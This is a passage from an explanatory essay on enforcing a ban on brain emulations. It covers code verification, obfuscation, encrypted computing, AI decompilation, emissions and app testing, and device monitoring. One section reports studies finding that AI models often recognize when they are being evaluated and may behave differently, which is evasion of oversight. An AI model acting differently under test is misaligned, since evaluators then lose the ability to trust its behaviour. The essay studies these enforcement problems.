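A law could require the same of any computer big enough to run an emulation. Today that would ban nearly all useful software, because hardly any of it is in a form a checker could verify. A few licensed hosts might be able to comply, but the public could not.

### Making the author prove it

In 1997 George Necula, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described proof-carrying code, a way to reduce those false alarms. The recipient of a program publishes a precise safety rule, and the program's author attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. Before running the program, the recipient's computer works out from the code what needs to be proved and checks that the attached proof proves it.

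The person who knows the program best finds the proof, which can require ingenuity. The recipient only has to check it, which is mechanical, and doesn't have to trust that person. If somebody alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the rule. Necula and Peter Lee tried this on small programs that filter network traffic, and each proof took milliseconds to check.

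The method requires an exact, machine-readable rule. "This program never starts a second copy while the first is running" might qualify, and so might "this program records every pause and deletion in a log". No one has an exact statement of "this program is not an emulation", and recognizing suffering in code is even further off. Proof-carrying code therefore looks best suited to a licensed host that wants to show it treats its emulations properly. It does not stop someone from running an unapproved program on a computer that doesn't require proofs.

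### Obfuscation

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. Programmers often write code that is hard to understand without intending to. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a fuller version of a 2001 paper, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) remark that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs".

An ideal form of obfuscation would turn a program into a "virtual black box". Someone with the code could efficiently work out only what they could also work out by just running the program on inputs of their choice. Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program.

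The proof centers on two programs, a vault and a tester. The vault returns a secret number if it receives the right password, and zero otherwise. The tester takes another program as input and prints a confidential message if that program turns the password into the secret number. Anyone who has the vault's code, however scrambled, can feed it to the tester and read the message, but someone who can only run the two programs without seeing their code would have to guess the password. Barak and colleagues then combine the two into a single program with the same weakness.

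This is less helpful to inspectors than it may sound. The paper describes its example as somewhat contrived, and the proof does not rule out thoroughly obfuscating an emulation program. But it does show that having a program's code can be more useful than unlimited testing.

Researchers then turned to a weaker guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For years every known construction depended on new and poorly understood mathematical assumptions, and cryptographers broke several of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave a construction based on four assumptions that cryptographers had studied for longer. One is that large systems of linear equations are hard to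 solve when their right-hand sides contain small random errors.

An obfuscator of this kind hides which of several equivalent methods a program uses to compute its outputs, but not the outputs themselves, the program's size, or any secret that every equivalent version would reveal. This could be a problem for a law on emulations, which has to distinguish an emulation from a simulation by their internal workings. If a simulation gave exactly the same outputs as an emulation, and a programmer padded the smaller program to the size of the larger, no inspector could tell them apart after obfuscation.

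It is unknown whether an exactly equivalent simulation of a person could exist at any manageable size, and without one the guarantee implies nothing about emulations. The construction is also only theoretical. Jain and colleagues prove that the obfuscator runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size, but it could still be hopelessly slow on a petabyte of brain data.

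The obfuscation that companies sell has no such proof. Denuvo's protection of video games relies partly on it, and pirates have often broken it within weeks. An inspector with similar skills and a court order could presumably do the same, though perhaps only for a few suspects at a time.

### Computing on encrypted data

Files protected by ordinary encryption must be decrypted before a computer can use them. Fully homomorphic encryption removes that limit. A customer sends encrypted data to another party, who computes on it in encrypted form and returns an encrypted result that only the customer can read. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains that the party doing the computing learns nothing about the input or any intermediate value. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first scheme that could do this for arbitrary calculations.

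An emulation's owner could keep it encrypted while running it in a rented data centre. An inspector who copied every disk and watched every step would find only encrypted numbers unless the owner handed over the key. The data centre's operator would normally know which equations were being computed, and might guess that they described neurons. The owner could hide the equations too, but that would take more computation.

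The enforcer's main protection is that computing on encrypted data is extremely slow. Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*, quoting an *IEEE Spectrum* article from March 2026, puts the slowdown on today's processors at a factor of thousands or even tens of thousands.

Language models are the nearest thing to an emulation that anyone has run under encryption, and their speed depends heavily on the task. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports 8.1 seconds for BERT-Base, a small model that classifies text, on eight high-end consumer graphics cards. Generating text is far slower. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) needed 544 seconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Processing the prompt took another 4,630 seconds before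 the first token. Without encryption, the same chip produces such a token in a few milliseconds, so encryption made it roughly a hundred thousand times slower.

A person emulated at a ten-thousandth of normal speed would take 27 years to live through one day. The owner of a hidden emulation would need roughly ten thousand times the hardware to bring it back to normal speed, even if the work divided perfectly among the machines. The memory required also grows. The weights of Meta's Llama 3 8B normally occupy about 16 gigabytes, but *Cerium* (2025), a system that runs the model under encryption, has to manage terabytes. A private citizen couldn't hide an emulation this way at close to today's prices, and a government that did so would need a very large building to house the hardware.

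Encrypted computing is getting faster, though. Kanpak and Unat's system took 4,715 seconds per token before they optimized it, nearly nine times as long as it did afterward. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes Themis, a system that runs Llama 3 8B on an encrypted 128-token prompt in about 366 seconds on one H100, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier design on the same hardware. Intel's experimental Heracles chip speeds up some encrypted calculations as much as 5,000-fold. Encryption needn't make the results worse, either, since *Cerium*'s encrypted version of BERT-Base was as accurate as the ordinary one. Emulation of humans is probably decades away, so writing a law that relies on encrypted computing staying slow would be a considerable risk.

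### Clean source code, altered program

Inspectors would prefer source code to machine instructions, and a law could require firms to hand it over, but the program a firm runs might not match that code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 that this can happen even when everyone involved is honest about the source code they have.

Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* described a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, with two secret additions. When it translated the program that checks users' passwords, it inserted a way in for Thompson. When it translated the compiler's own source code, it inserted both additions again. Thompson could then delete them from the source code, because the finished compiler would insert them again whenever somebody used it to rebuild the compiler. An inspector could read every line of source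 code for both programs and find nothing wrong.

As a remedy, Cohen suggested rebuilding the software with new versions different enough that the altered compiler wouldn't recognize them. David A. Wheeler later developed a test in which an investigator rebuilds a suspect compiler with the help of an independent one and compares the results bit by bit. Many open-source projects now try to ensure that anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. An inspector could use this property to check whether a firm's source code corresponds to the program on its machines.

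In 2024 somebody hid a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. Part of it was in the packages that users downloaded but not in the public source code repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long.

Even if an emulation program matched its source code exactly, an inspector who read only the code would learn that the machine could run brains, but not which brain it was running. The same program could run a mouse, a consenting adult or a stolen scan, depending on which data file it loaded.

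### AI that rebuilds source code

Inspectors can avoid relying on the owner's source code by reverse engineering the finished program. This is hard because a compiler removes most of the names and structure that made the source code readable. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) lists malware analysis, security audits, criminal investigations and cracking copy protection among the uses of reverse engineering.

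Reading code has helped enforce rules before. In 2023 three Polish hackers, including Michał Kowalczyk, reported finding hidden routines in the control software of trains made by Newag. They said the routines disabled trains that had spent time in competitors' workshops. Newag denied responsibility. Researchers have used similar methods to find cheating routines in the firmware of diesel cars. Both cases took specialists a long time, which would be a serious obstacle to inspecting thousands of computers.

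AI has now made part of this work much faster. On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, a site where volunteers rebuilt the source code of old video games, announced that it was closing. According to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), the site's administrator wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years, but that models such as GPT-6 Astra had sped the work up so much that the community around it had broken down. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes a developer who used 17 AI agents to rebuild a playable version of a 2009 *Call of Duty* game from the finished program.

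Decompilation suits AI because a computer can check the result. The aim is usually to write source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original game. *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* (Willison, 2025) describes how the programmer Chris Lewis did this for *Snowboard Kids 2*, a 1999 Nintendo 64 game. An AI agent can try, compare and try again for hours without human help. An exact match would give an inspector strong evidence that the rebuilt source code left nothing out. It would also partly answer Thompson's problem, since the inspector would be studying the program that actually runs.

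TechSpot adds that many of the recent successes finished projects that volunteers had already worked on for five or six years. An inspector who seized an unfamiliar program would not have that earlier work to build on. The match also confirms only that the translation is faithful. Someone still has to read the translated code and notice what is wrong with it, without a reference to check their conclusions against.

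For *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (2026), Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues added secret routines to open-source server programs and asked AI models to find them in the compiled programs using standard reverse-engineering tools. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the routines, though the researchers hadn't tried hard to hide them. In one case it located the function that let an outsider run commands on the machine, but classified it as part of the program's normal work and didn't investigate further. Across the models tested, 28% of the checks on clean programs produced a false alarm.

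A later results table in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* includes a GPT-5.2 model that found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so the true false alarm rate could still be several percent. All of these models are well behind the ones that broke up the decompilation community in October, and current models very likely do much better.

Grabowski and colleagues think a practical detector would need a false alarm rate below 0.001%. Even at that rate, scanning a billion computers to find 1,000 forbidden emulations would wrongly flag about 10,000 machines. AI reverse engineering therefore seems more promising for examining computers that inspectors already have reason to suspect, where it could cut months of specialist work to days, at least if the program isn't heavily obfuscated.

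The same models also help people who want to keep their software from being recognized. Koebler reports that small game developers are finding AI-made copies of their games, written without the original code, and that working imitations of Adobe and Microsoft Office programs appeared within days of each other. An enforcer who searched for code from a list of banned emulation programs would miss any version that an AI model had written from scratch.

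## Testing programs: diesel engines, app stores and AI models

An inspector who can't understand a program's code can still run the program and see what it does. Governments and companies check most regulated software this way, from engine controllers to children's games. The results are good evidence of how a program behaves in ordinary use only if neither the program nor the people running it can detect that it is being tested.

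If a program breaks a rule in 1% of its working sessions, an inspector who watches 299 sessions chosen at random has a 95% chance of seeing a violation. If the program detects nine in ten inspections and follows the rule during those, the inspector needs 2,995 sessions for the same chance. In general, if a program breaks the rule in a share *s* of working sessions and detects a share *r* of inspections, the chance of catching it at least once in *n* inspections is 1 − (1 − *s*(1 − *r*))^*n*. If the program detects every inspection (*r* = 1), the chance is zero for any number of inspections.

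Volkswagen's diesel cars came close to that last case for eight model years.

### The test that Volkswagen passed

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage health and help to form smog. Before selling a new model in the United States, a manufacturer had to show that the car met emissions limits when tested on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that let a car drive in place. The main test takes 31 minutes and follows a fixed pattern of speeds over the equivalent of 11 miles. The pattern is public so that any laboratory can repeat the test and get a comparable result. The limit for Volkswagen's diesels was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile.

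US law also banned defeat devices, which are parts or programs that make emission controls less effective under normal driving conditions. There were exceptions for purposes such as starting the engine and preventing accidents.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen's engineers began work in 2006 on a diesel engine to meet new, stricter American emissions limits. They concluded that they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy, and decided to cheat. The car's software recognized the official test and ran the emission controls properly during it. On the road the controls did much less, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

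About 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 sold in the United States had such software. Volkswagen's own account, *The Emissions Issue*, gives a worldwide total of around eleven million affected vehicles.

### Three cars on the road

By 2011 European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times as much nitrogen oxide as European limits allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to find out how diesels sold under American rules compared. The award was about $69,000, roughly a third of the budget the team had proposed, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

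For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put a portable emissions analyser in each of three diesel vehicles and drove them over five routes in California. The routes included a motorway near Los Angeles, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. The team also drove one vehicle nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. A California state laboratory tested two of the three vehicles on its dynamometer, which gave the team official results to compare with their own.

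| Vehicle | Laboratory result | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on the mountain road |

The 2014 report did not name the vehicles' makers. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two with the worst emissions as Volkswagens.

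The difference between the laboratory and road results was odd. A car with a broken exhaust system should have failed in both places, and the team had scanned all three cars for faults and found none. They had also checked the portable analyser against the laboratory's instruments. If anything, the road tests should have been easier to pass, because they began with warm engines, which usually pollute less than cold ones.

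Road testing worked because the software checked for the conditions of the official test, which a drive up a mountain didn't resemble. The researchers didn't need to know that the software existed or suspect anyone of cheating, but they did need to test the cars in varied driving conditions. On the trip to Seattle, Vehicle B emitted six times the limit on average but stayed below it on flat stretches of motorway at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. A team that had tested it only there would have found no excess emissions.

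Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and limited their conclusions to the three vehicles. Regulators took about another year and a half to establish the cause. They retested the cars and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions, which Volkswagen employees answered with invented technical problems. Meanwhile, the company gave existing cars a software update that made them better at recognizing a test, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement. Volkswagen admitted the defeat device to the regulators on 3 September 2015, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the case public on 18 September.

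Fox Business' *Audit* reports that outside experts told the EPA's auditors there had been no clear warning signs of Volkswagen's cheating. That seems a little generous, since the European results had been available for years and gave a reason to test cars on the road. The agency announced on 25 September 2015 that it would screen for defeat devices. Within six weeks it had accused Volkswagen of using a second one, in larger engines, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The company then told the agency that this device had been in all its three-litre American diesels since 2009. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) judged the new controls effective.

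Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017, and one settlement required it to road-test its cars with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed it. By July 2026 the scandal had cost it more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. Penalties that large can make up for a low detection rate, but only if the offender has billions of euros and can be found.

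### Searching the engine software

Once investigators knew what Volkswagen had done, they could look for it in the code. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined 926 firmware images, which are copies of the software in a car's engine controller. Some came from a collection shared among car-tuning enthusiasts and others from Volkswagen's official website for repair shops. The researchers wrote a tool that looked for code comparing the car's journey so far with stored driving patterns, then checked whether those patterns matched official tests. It flagged 406 of the images (44%), spanning eight years and more than a dozen models.

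A car's software could contain the code without using it, as in six images for the Amarok, a pickup truck, where the routine's settings were switched off. The researchers therefore checked whether the result of the comparison could affect exhaust gas recirculation, one of the emission controls. It could in at least 268 of the flagged images, and in 247 of those they confirmed that the settings changed with the result.

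The tool was at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on a dynamometer, but it could recognize only defeat devices built like Volkswagen's. The team found a different kind in the Fiat 500X by reading its software and documentation by hand. It worked on a different principle, so the tool would have missed it. Nobody knows how many of the 520 images that passed had something similar, so the study doesn't give a detection rate. The 44% also isn't an estimate of how common cheating was in the car industry, because the images were not a random sample.

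Tests of three cars with a portable analyser first exposed a fraud that nobody had been looking for, and code analysis then showed how far it had spread. The halting argument rules out a tool that finds every such routine, but a tool that finds more copies of a known one can evidently be very useful. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in a UC San Diego statement that dynamometer testing was "just not enough anymore".

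### When a gap is not proof

A car can be legal even if it is cleaner in the laboratory than on the road. In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on claims that Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën had also fitted defeat devices. The case used 20 sample vehicles and was part of lawsuits by about 1.6 million people. The High Court's summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), explains that a defeat device must sense something about the test, and its purpose must be to make the emission controls work better during the test. Both sides accepted that the cars didn't have to meet the test's limits outside it.

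Most of the claims failed on that definition, but the court made adverse findings about a coolant-temperature setting in some Mercedes cars and a fuel-injection strategy in some older Peugeot-Citroën models. It also found the measurements hard to interpret, because no method of isolating the effect of one software setting on emissions was entirely satisfactory. Yet analysis on paper alone would usually not be enough to prove that a setting had made the emissions controls less effective.

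Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the claimants' lawyers said courts elsewhere in Europe read the law much more broadly, and that they might appeal. The High Court said that on a broader reading it would have found defeat devices in cars from each of the leading manufacturers in the case. So the same measurements of the same cars could lead to very different verdicts, depending on what the claimants had to prove. A law on emulations that applied at all times, whatever the operator's purpose, would be much easier to enforce by testing than one that required proof that the operator intended to deceive inspectors.

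### Millions of apps

Apple and Google test software on a far larger scale than any car regulator, because they review apps before offering them in their stores. Apple reviewed about 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected 1.9 million of them. Google said it had blocked 2.36 million apps that year for breaking its rules. Some of the rejected apps passed later, after their developers fixed them. These figures don't measure how many bad apps got through.

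Some developers have made their apps behave differently for reviewers than for users. In 2017 *The New York Times* reported that Uber had been identifying iPhones even after their owners deleted its app, which Apple's rules forbade, and that Uber had hidden this from staff at Apple's headquarters. Apple employees working elsewhere noticed it, so this deception, like Volkswagen's, was discovered by people checking somewhere the company hadn't prepared for.

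Approval also applies only to the app as it was when it was reviewed. In August 2020 Epic Games switched on its own payment system in the game *Fortnite* after Apple had approved the app without it. Epic announced the change, so Apple could easily remove the game the same day. A developer that made such a change without announcing it might have stayed in the store longer.

Outsiders can test apps in bulk too. In *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018) tested whether 5,855 popular free Android apps for children complied with the main US law on children's online privacy. They ran the apps on phones with a modified operating system that recorded what personal data each app read and where it sent the data. A program tapped at random on each app's screen for ten minutes, so no person had to use the apps.

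About 57% of the apps appeared to break the law. Nearly 5% sent out a child's location or contact details without a parent's consent, and 19% collected personal data using code from outside companies whose terms banned its use in children's apps. All the developers had joined a Google program for family apps, which required them to declare that they complied with the law.

Ten minutes of random tapping will miss whatever an app does after a login screen or on the second day of use, so the true share could be higher. Some of the flagged apps may have collected the data lawfully. But the method was good enough to support enforcement. Later that year, New Mexico's attorney general sued the game developer Tiny Lab Productions, along with Google and several advertising companies, over data that children's games had collected.

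The study probably did so well because few of the developers were hiding anything. Most of the violations came from advertising code they had added to their apps, often without turning on its settings for children. Careless violations like these occur whether or not an app is being tested, so a cheap automatic test can find many of them. A developer who expected ten minutes of random tapping and wanted to hide a violation would have been harder to catch.

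Since December 2020 Apple has also required developers to state on a label what data their apps collect. Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, put invented personal data on iPhones, installed 1,687 apps from the German store and recorded what the apps sent out, without touching the screen again. At least 276 of them, or 16%, sent data that their labels didn't mention. The researchers concluded that Apple had not been checking the labels when it approved the apps. Apple rejects nearly two million submissions a year, but it evidently still accepted labels that a fairly simple test would have shown to be wrong.

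### AI models that recognize a test

AI models can sometimes recognize a test even when nobody has programmed them to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and others from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the evaluation about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In the same year Anthropic reported that in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so the true rate of suspicion could be much higher. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. In February 2026 the evaluation group Apollo Research declined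 to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect the results to reveal much about its real inclinations. Models have become far more capable since then, and have probably got better at recognizing tests. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore still worth taking seriously, but good behaviour is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere unless the evaluators can show that the model took the test for real work.

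### Testing an emulation

A government could test a licensed emulation company in much the same way as it tests a carmaker. It could hold official inspections and also send inspectors posing as ordinary clients at times they chose. An inspector might hire an emulated accountant for a week and ask it during the work how long it had been running and whether it ever rested. If the accountants seen in official inspections were cheerful and well rested, but those hired by undercover inspectors were exhausted, the gap would be a reason to investigate, as it was with the cars.

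Interviewing an emulation would be harder to get right than testing a diesel car on a mountain road. An emulated accountant could guess at least as well as a language model that it is talking to an inspector, and the company may have threatened to delete it if it complains. If the company had restored it from an earlier save, even an honest answer might not help, because the emulation would not remember what happened between the save and the restoration. An inspector would also learn very little about the other copies by talking to one.

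The West Virginia team could also measure nitrogen oxides with their own equipment, because the gases come out of the exhaust pipe whatever the software reports. A client of an emulation company, however, receives only what the company's computers send. An inspector would want evidence that doesn't depend on those computers, such as a record, made by equipment the company couldn't alter, of every pause, copy and deletion.

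The firmware study suggests that regulators could also require a licensed company to hand over the program it runs, so that inspectors could search it for code that behaves differently during inspections. This would work best after a first scandal had shown inspectors what to look for. It would be less effective against a manager who simply told staff to follow the rules during inspections.

These testing programs don't cover a person who runs a stolen scan at home. Volkswagen submitted its cars for testing because it couldn't sell them without a certificate, and app developers submit their apps for review because the stores have the customers. The West Virginia researchers didn't need Volkswagen's cooperation, because the cars were on public sale. The owner of a private emulation needs no certificate and may have nothing to sell, so a tester would first have to find out that the emulation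 existed.

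## Monitoring programs on people's own machines

A monitoring program on every computer might be the cheapest way to find a private emulation. Record companies, game studios, Apple and the Chinese government have all developed such programs for other purposes, but only the game studios still run theirs on a large scale.

### How a monitor works

The owner of a computer may install a monitoring program, the manufacturer may supply it with the machine, or it may come with another product. Once running, it examines files, other programs or the user's activity, and compares them with a list of forbidden items or a statistical model of forbidden behaviour. If it finds a match, it may block the activity, report it to someone elsewhere, or both. It also has to fetch updates, because a list of banned programs goes out of date whenever someone writes a new program that belongs on it.

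The monitor runs on hardware that belongs to the person under suspicion. Someone with full control of a computer can refuse the monitor, remove it, stop its updates, cut off its reports, or buy another computer. Antivirus programs rarely face this problem, because owners want them to work. In game cheating, however, "the end user is the attacker", as the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* puts it, and the user helps the cheat to succeed. Anyone hiding an emulation would likewise help it evade the monitor.

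Without building the monitor into the chip, its sponsor can keep it on a machine by hiding it from the owner, getting a law passed that requires it, or withholding something owners want if they remove it.

### Sony BMG's music discs

Sony BMG, then the world's second largest record company, tried hiding its software. By 2005 it was selling music CDs with one of two copy-protection programs, XCP or MediaMax, which it had bought from small suppliers. Halderman and Felten, in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, argue that the aim can't have been to stop file sharing, since a single unprotected copy would supply everyone. They think the company wanted to limit copying between friends and control what customers did with their songs, perhaps to charge for some uses.

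The software started by itself when a customer put the disc into a Windows computer. XCP's installer checked whether any of nearly 200 listed copying programs was running, and ejected the disc if one was still open after 30 seconds. Once installed, XCP and MediaMax stopped other programs from reading protected discs. The music players on many of the discs also contacted a server each time they ran, which let the company or its supplier record the album in the drive, the time, and the internet address.

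Halderman and Felten count more than 4.7 million discs with XCP and over 20 million with MediaMax. In its 2007 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, gave lower figures for discs sold, about 3 million with XCP and 14.1 million with MediaMax.

XCP hid its files with a rootkit, a kind of software that intruders use to avoid detection on a computer. Mark Russinovich, an engineer, found it by accident while testing a rootkit detector and published the discovery on 31 October 2005. Any program could use the rootkit to hide, and at least two malicious ones did. MediaMax installed itself before asking permission and stayed even if the customer refused. Sony BMG's early programs for removing the software left computers open to attack from any website.

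The company recalled the XCP discs and faced class actions and government investigations. The FTC's *CDs' Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks* describes a settlement. The agency's chair, Deborah Platt Majoras, said "Consumers' computers belong to them", and the company agreed to get consent before installing such software, provide a way to remove it, and pay customers up to $150 for damage to their computers.

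Halderman and Felten judged that CD copy protection was mostly ineffective and unlikely to improve. The list of copying programs could not change once a disc had left the factory. When customers asked, Sony BMG even told them how to get songs onto an iPod without the protection.

Halderman and Felten also point out that owners protect their computers by knowing and controlling what runs on them, which any hidden monitor has to prevent. A government might write better software than Sony BMG's suppliers did, but it could hardly keep a program secret on a billion machines when the people with the most to hide would be looking for it.

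### Green Dam

In 2009 the Chinese government legally required manufacturers to supply a filtering program, Green Dam Youth Escort, with every computer sold in the country after 1 July. The stated purpose was to protect children. According to the OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam*, the program could also block political and religious content, which China had until then filtered mainly on its networks.

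The program was already widely distributed before the deadline. CircleID (2009) quoted a press release that reported over 3 million downloads since the end of March, installations on nearly 518,000 computers in about 2,279 schools, and more than 52.7 million units on which manufacturers had installed it. These figures give little indication of how many people left the program switched on.

Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009), in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, found that any website a user visited could take control of the computer. Such a flaw is especially serious in compulsory software, because one attack works on every machine that has the software. Chinese users also reported that Green Dam's picture filter, which looked for large areas of skin colour, blocked images of the cartoon cat Garfield.

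On 30 June, the day before the deadline, the government postponed the order. In August it said that home users could choose whether to install the program, but schools and internet cafés would still need it. Li, Chan and colleagues connect the reversal with intense international media attention in *An Analysis of the Green Dam Youth Escort Software*. Radio Free Asia's *Green Dam Flooded with Problems* also mentions bugs and widespread protests. The US government had objected too, on behalf of computer makers.

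So even a government with long experience of censorship gave up on putting a monitor in every home, at least in 2009. But because the order never took effect, nobody learned how many buyers would have removed the program. A competently written monitor might also have met less resistance.

### Anti-cheat software

Online games have the most successful monitors, because players have to keep them running to play. In a shooting game, a cheat program might show opponents through walls or aim the player's gun. To stop this, anti-cheat programs look for known cheats and for interference with the game. The strongest run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where they can inspect every other program.

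Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Cheat*, measured how well anti-cheat programs protect 11 popular shooting games. They wrote 14 tests, each imitating one building block of a cheat, and recorded whether the game blocked it, shut down or banned the player. They used the results to rank the games by strength of protection. They then collected prices from 21 websites that sold cheats, and for 37 days followed the status pages on which nine sellers announced whether each cheat was working.

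| Game | Strength of protection, out of 11 | Where the monitor runs | Average share of time that cheats worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 1st | Kernel, from startup | 50% |
| Fortnite | 2nd | Kernel | 70% |
| Battlefield 2042 | 3rd | Kernel | 88% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | 8th | Kernel | 72% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | Joint 9th | Outside the kernel | 86% |
| Battlefield 1 | 11th | Outside the kernel | 98% |

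Every game had cheats on sale, at $10 to $240 a month, but cheats for games with stronger protection tended to cost more and be interrupted more. The correlation between the strength of a game's protection and the average price of its cheats was 0.948, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation. The correlation between strength and the time that cheats worked was −0.765. A game's popularity had almost no connection with the price of its cheats. Collins and colleagues estimated that the 80 European and North American sites they surveyed had 30,000 to 174,000 buyers a month.

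Eleven games are a small sample, and sellers have a motive to exaggerate how often their products work. The researchers chose not to buy cheats and left out the checks that game companies make on their own servers, so they report no detection rate. Still, the price figures are convincing evidence that a monitor can make breaking a rule more expensive. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) likewise concludes that strong defences raise the cost of cheating without ending it.

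A higher price deters a teenager more than it would deter someone who has already paid for a petabyte of storage and the hardware to run an emulated person. The sellers in the study also needed cheats that ordinary customers could use on an unmodified copy of Windows. This gave the monitoring program an advantage it would not have against the owner of a hidden emulation, who could set up the computer in any way.

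A game company can shut out anyone who removes its monitoring program, and most honest players want it to. But a brain emulation can run without a game server or an internet connection. A government could require a monitoring program on every computer that goes online, but people could still run the emulation on a computer that never does.

A monitor in the kernel can do great damage if it fails. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security program, which runs in the kernel, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A government that required one monitoring program on a billion machines would run a similar risk with each update.

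### Matching known files on servers

Scanning works on a much larger scale when a company does it on its own servers, where users can't remove the scanner. US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, and many search for it voluntarily. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which received 21.3 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. All but about 170,000 came from companies, and five companies sent more than three quarters of them.

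Much of the searching is for copies of files that someone has already identified. NCMEC's analysts review a picture or video at least three times before adding its hash to a shared list. A hash is a short string of digits that a program calculates from a file to serve as its fingerprint. At the end of 2025 the list had more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies were using it.

The simplest kind of hash changes completely if one digit of the file changes. A modern hash of this kind, 256 binary digits long, has about 10^77 possible values. If a company compared a trillion innocent files with NCMEC's list, the chance of even one accidental match would be around one in 10^58. Companies also use hashes that stay nearly the same when somebody shrinks or crops a picture. These catch more copies but occasionally produce false matches.

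This method suits abuse images because people circulate the same ones for years. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times in material sent to NCMEC over two decades. Companies submitted 29.4 million images in 2025, of which fewer than half were distinct.

These figures don't give a detection rate or the number of offenders. More than 10% of the reports from companies were of little use to the police because they lacked enough information to work out where the offence had happened. But NCMEC passed on more than 53,000 reports that were urgent or concerned a child in imminent danger.

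Recognizing a new activity is harder than matching a file, because there is no known copy to compare it with. A program that looks for adults grooming children must classify conversations by their content, and innocent ones can look similar. A detector for emulations would have to recognize an unfamiliar program that updates billions of simulated neurons, without flagging a laboratory's harmless model of brain tissue.

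A well-known stolen scan would be much easier to detect. Its owner could publish a hash, and storage companies could search their servers for exact copies. Matching would fail for a scan that nobody had reported, and probably for an emulation that had been running for a while, because its stored state changes as it learns. Researchers might develop a hash that still matches after such changes, as they have for edited pictures. A match would still show only that someone had the file, and searching servers would never find a copy that stayed on a disk at home.

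### Apple's plan for the iPhone

Client-side scanning moves the comparison to the user's own device, which then reports any matches to someone else. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos this way before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. The phones would compare photos only with hashes that child safety organizations in at least two countries had supplied. Apple would learn nothing about an account until the account had about 30 matches. A staff member would then look at the matching photos and, if they showed abuse, report the user to NCMEC.

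The threshold was meant to prevent false alarms. Apple assumed that the system might wrongly match one innocent photo in a million. Someone with 100,000 photos would then have about a 10% chance of at least one false match, but the chance of 30 false matches would be below one in 10^60 if the errors were independent, which they might not be. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the hashing program from iPhones and produced unrelated pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that a second, secret hash on its servers and the human review would catch such cases.

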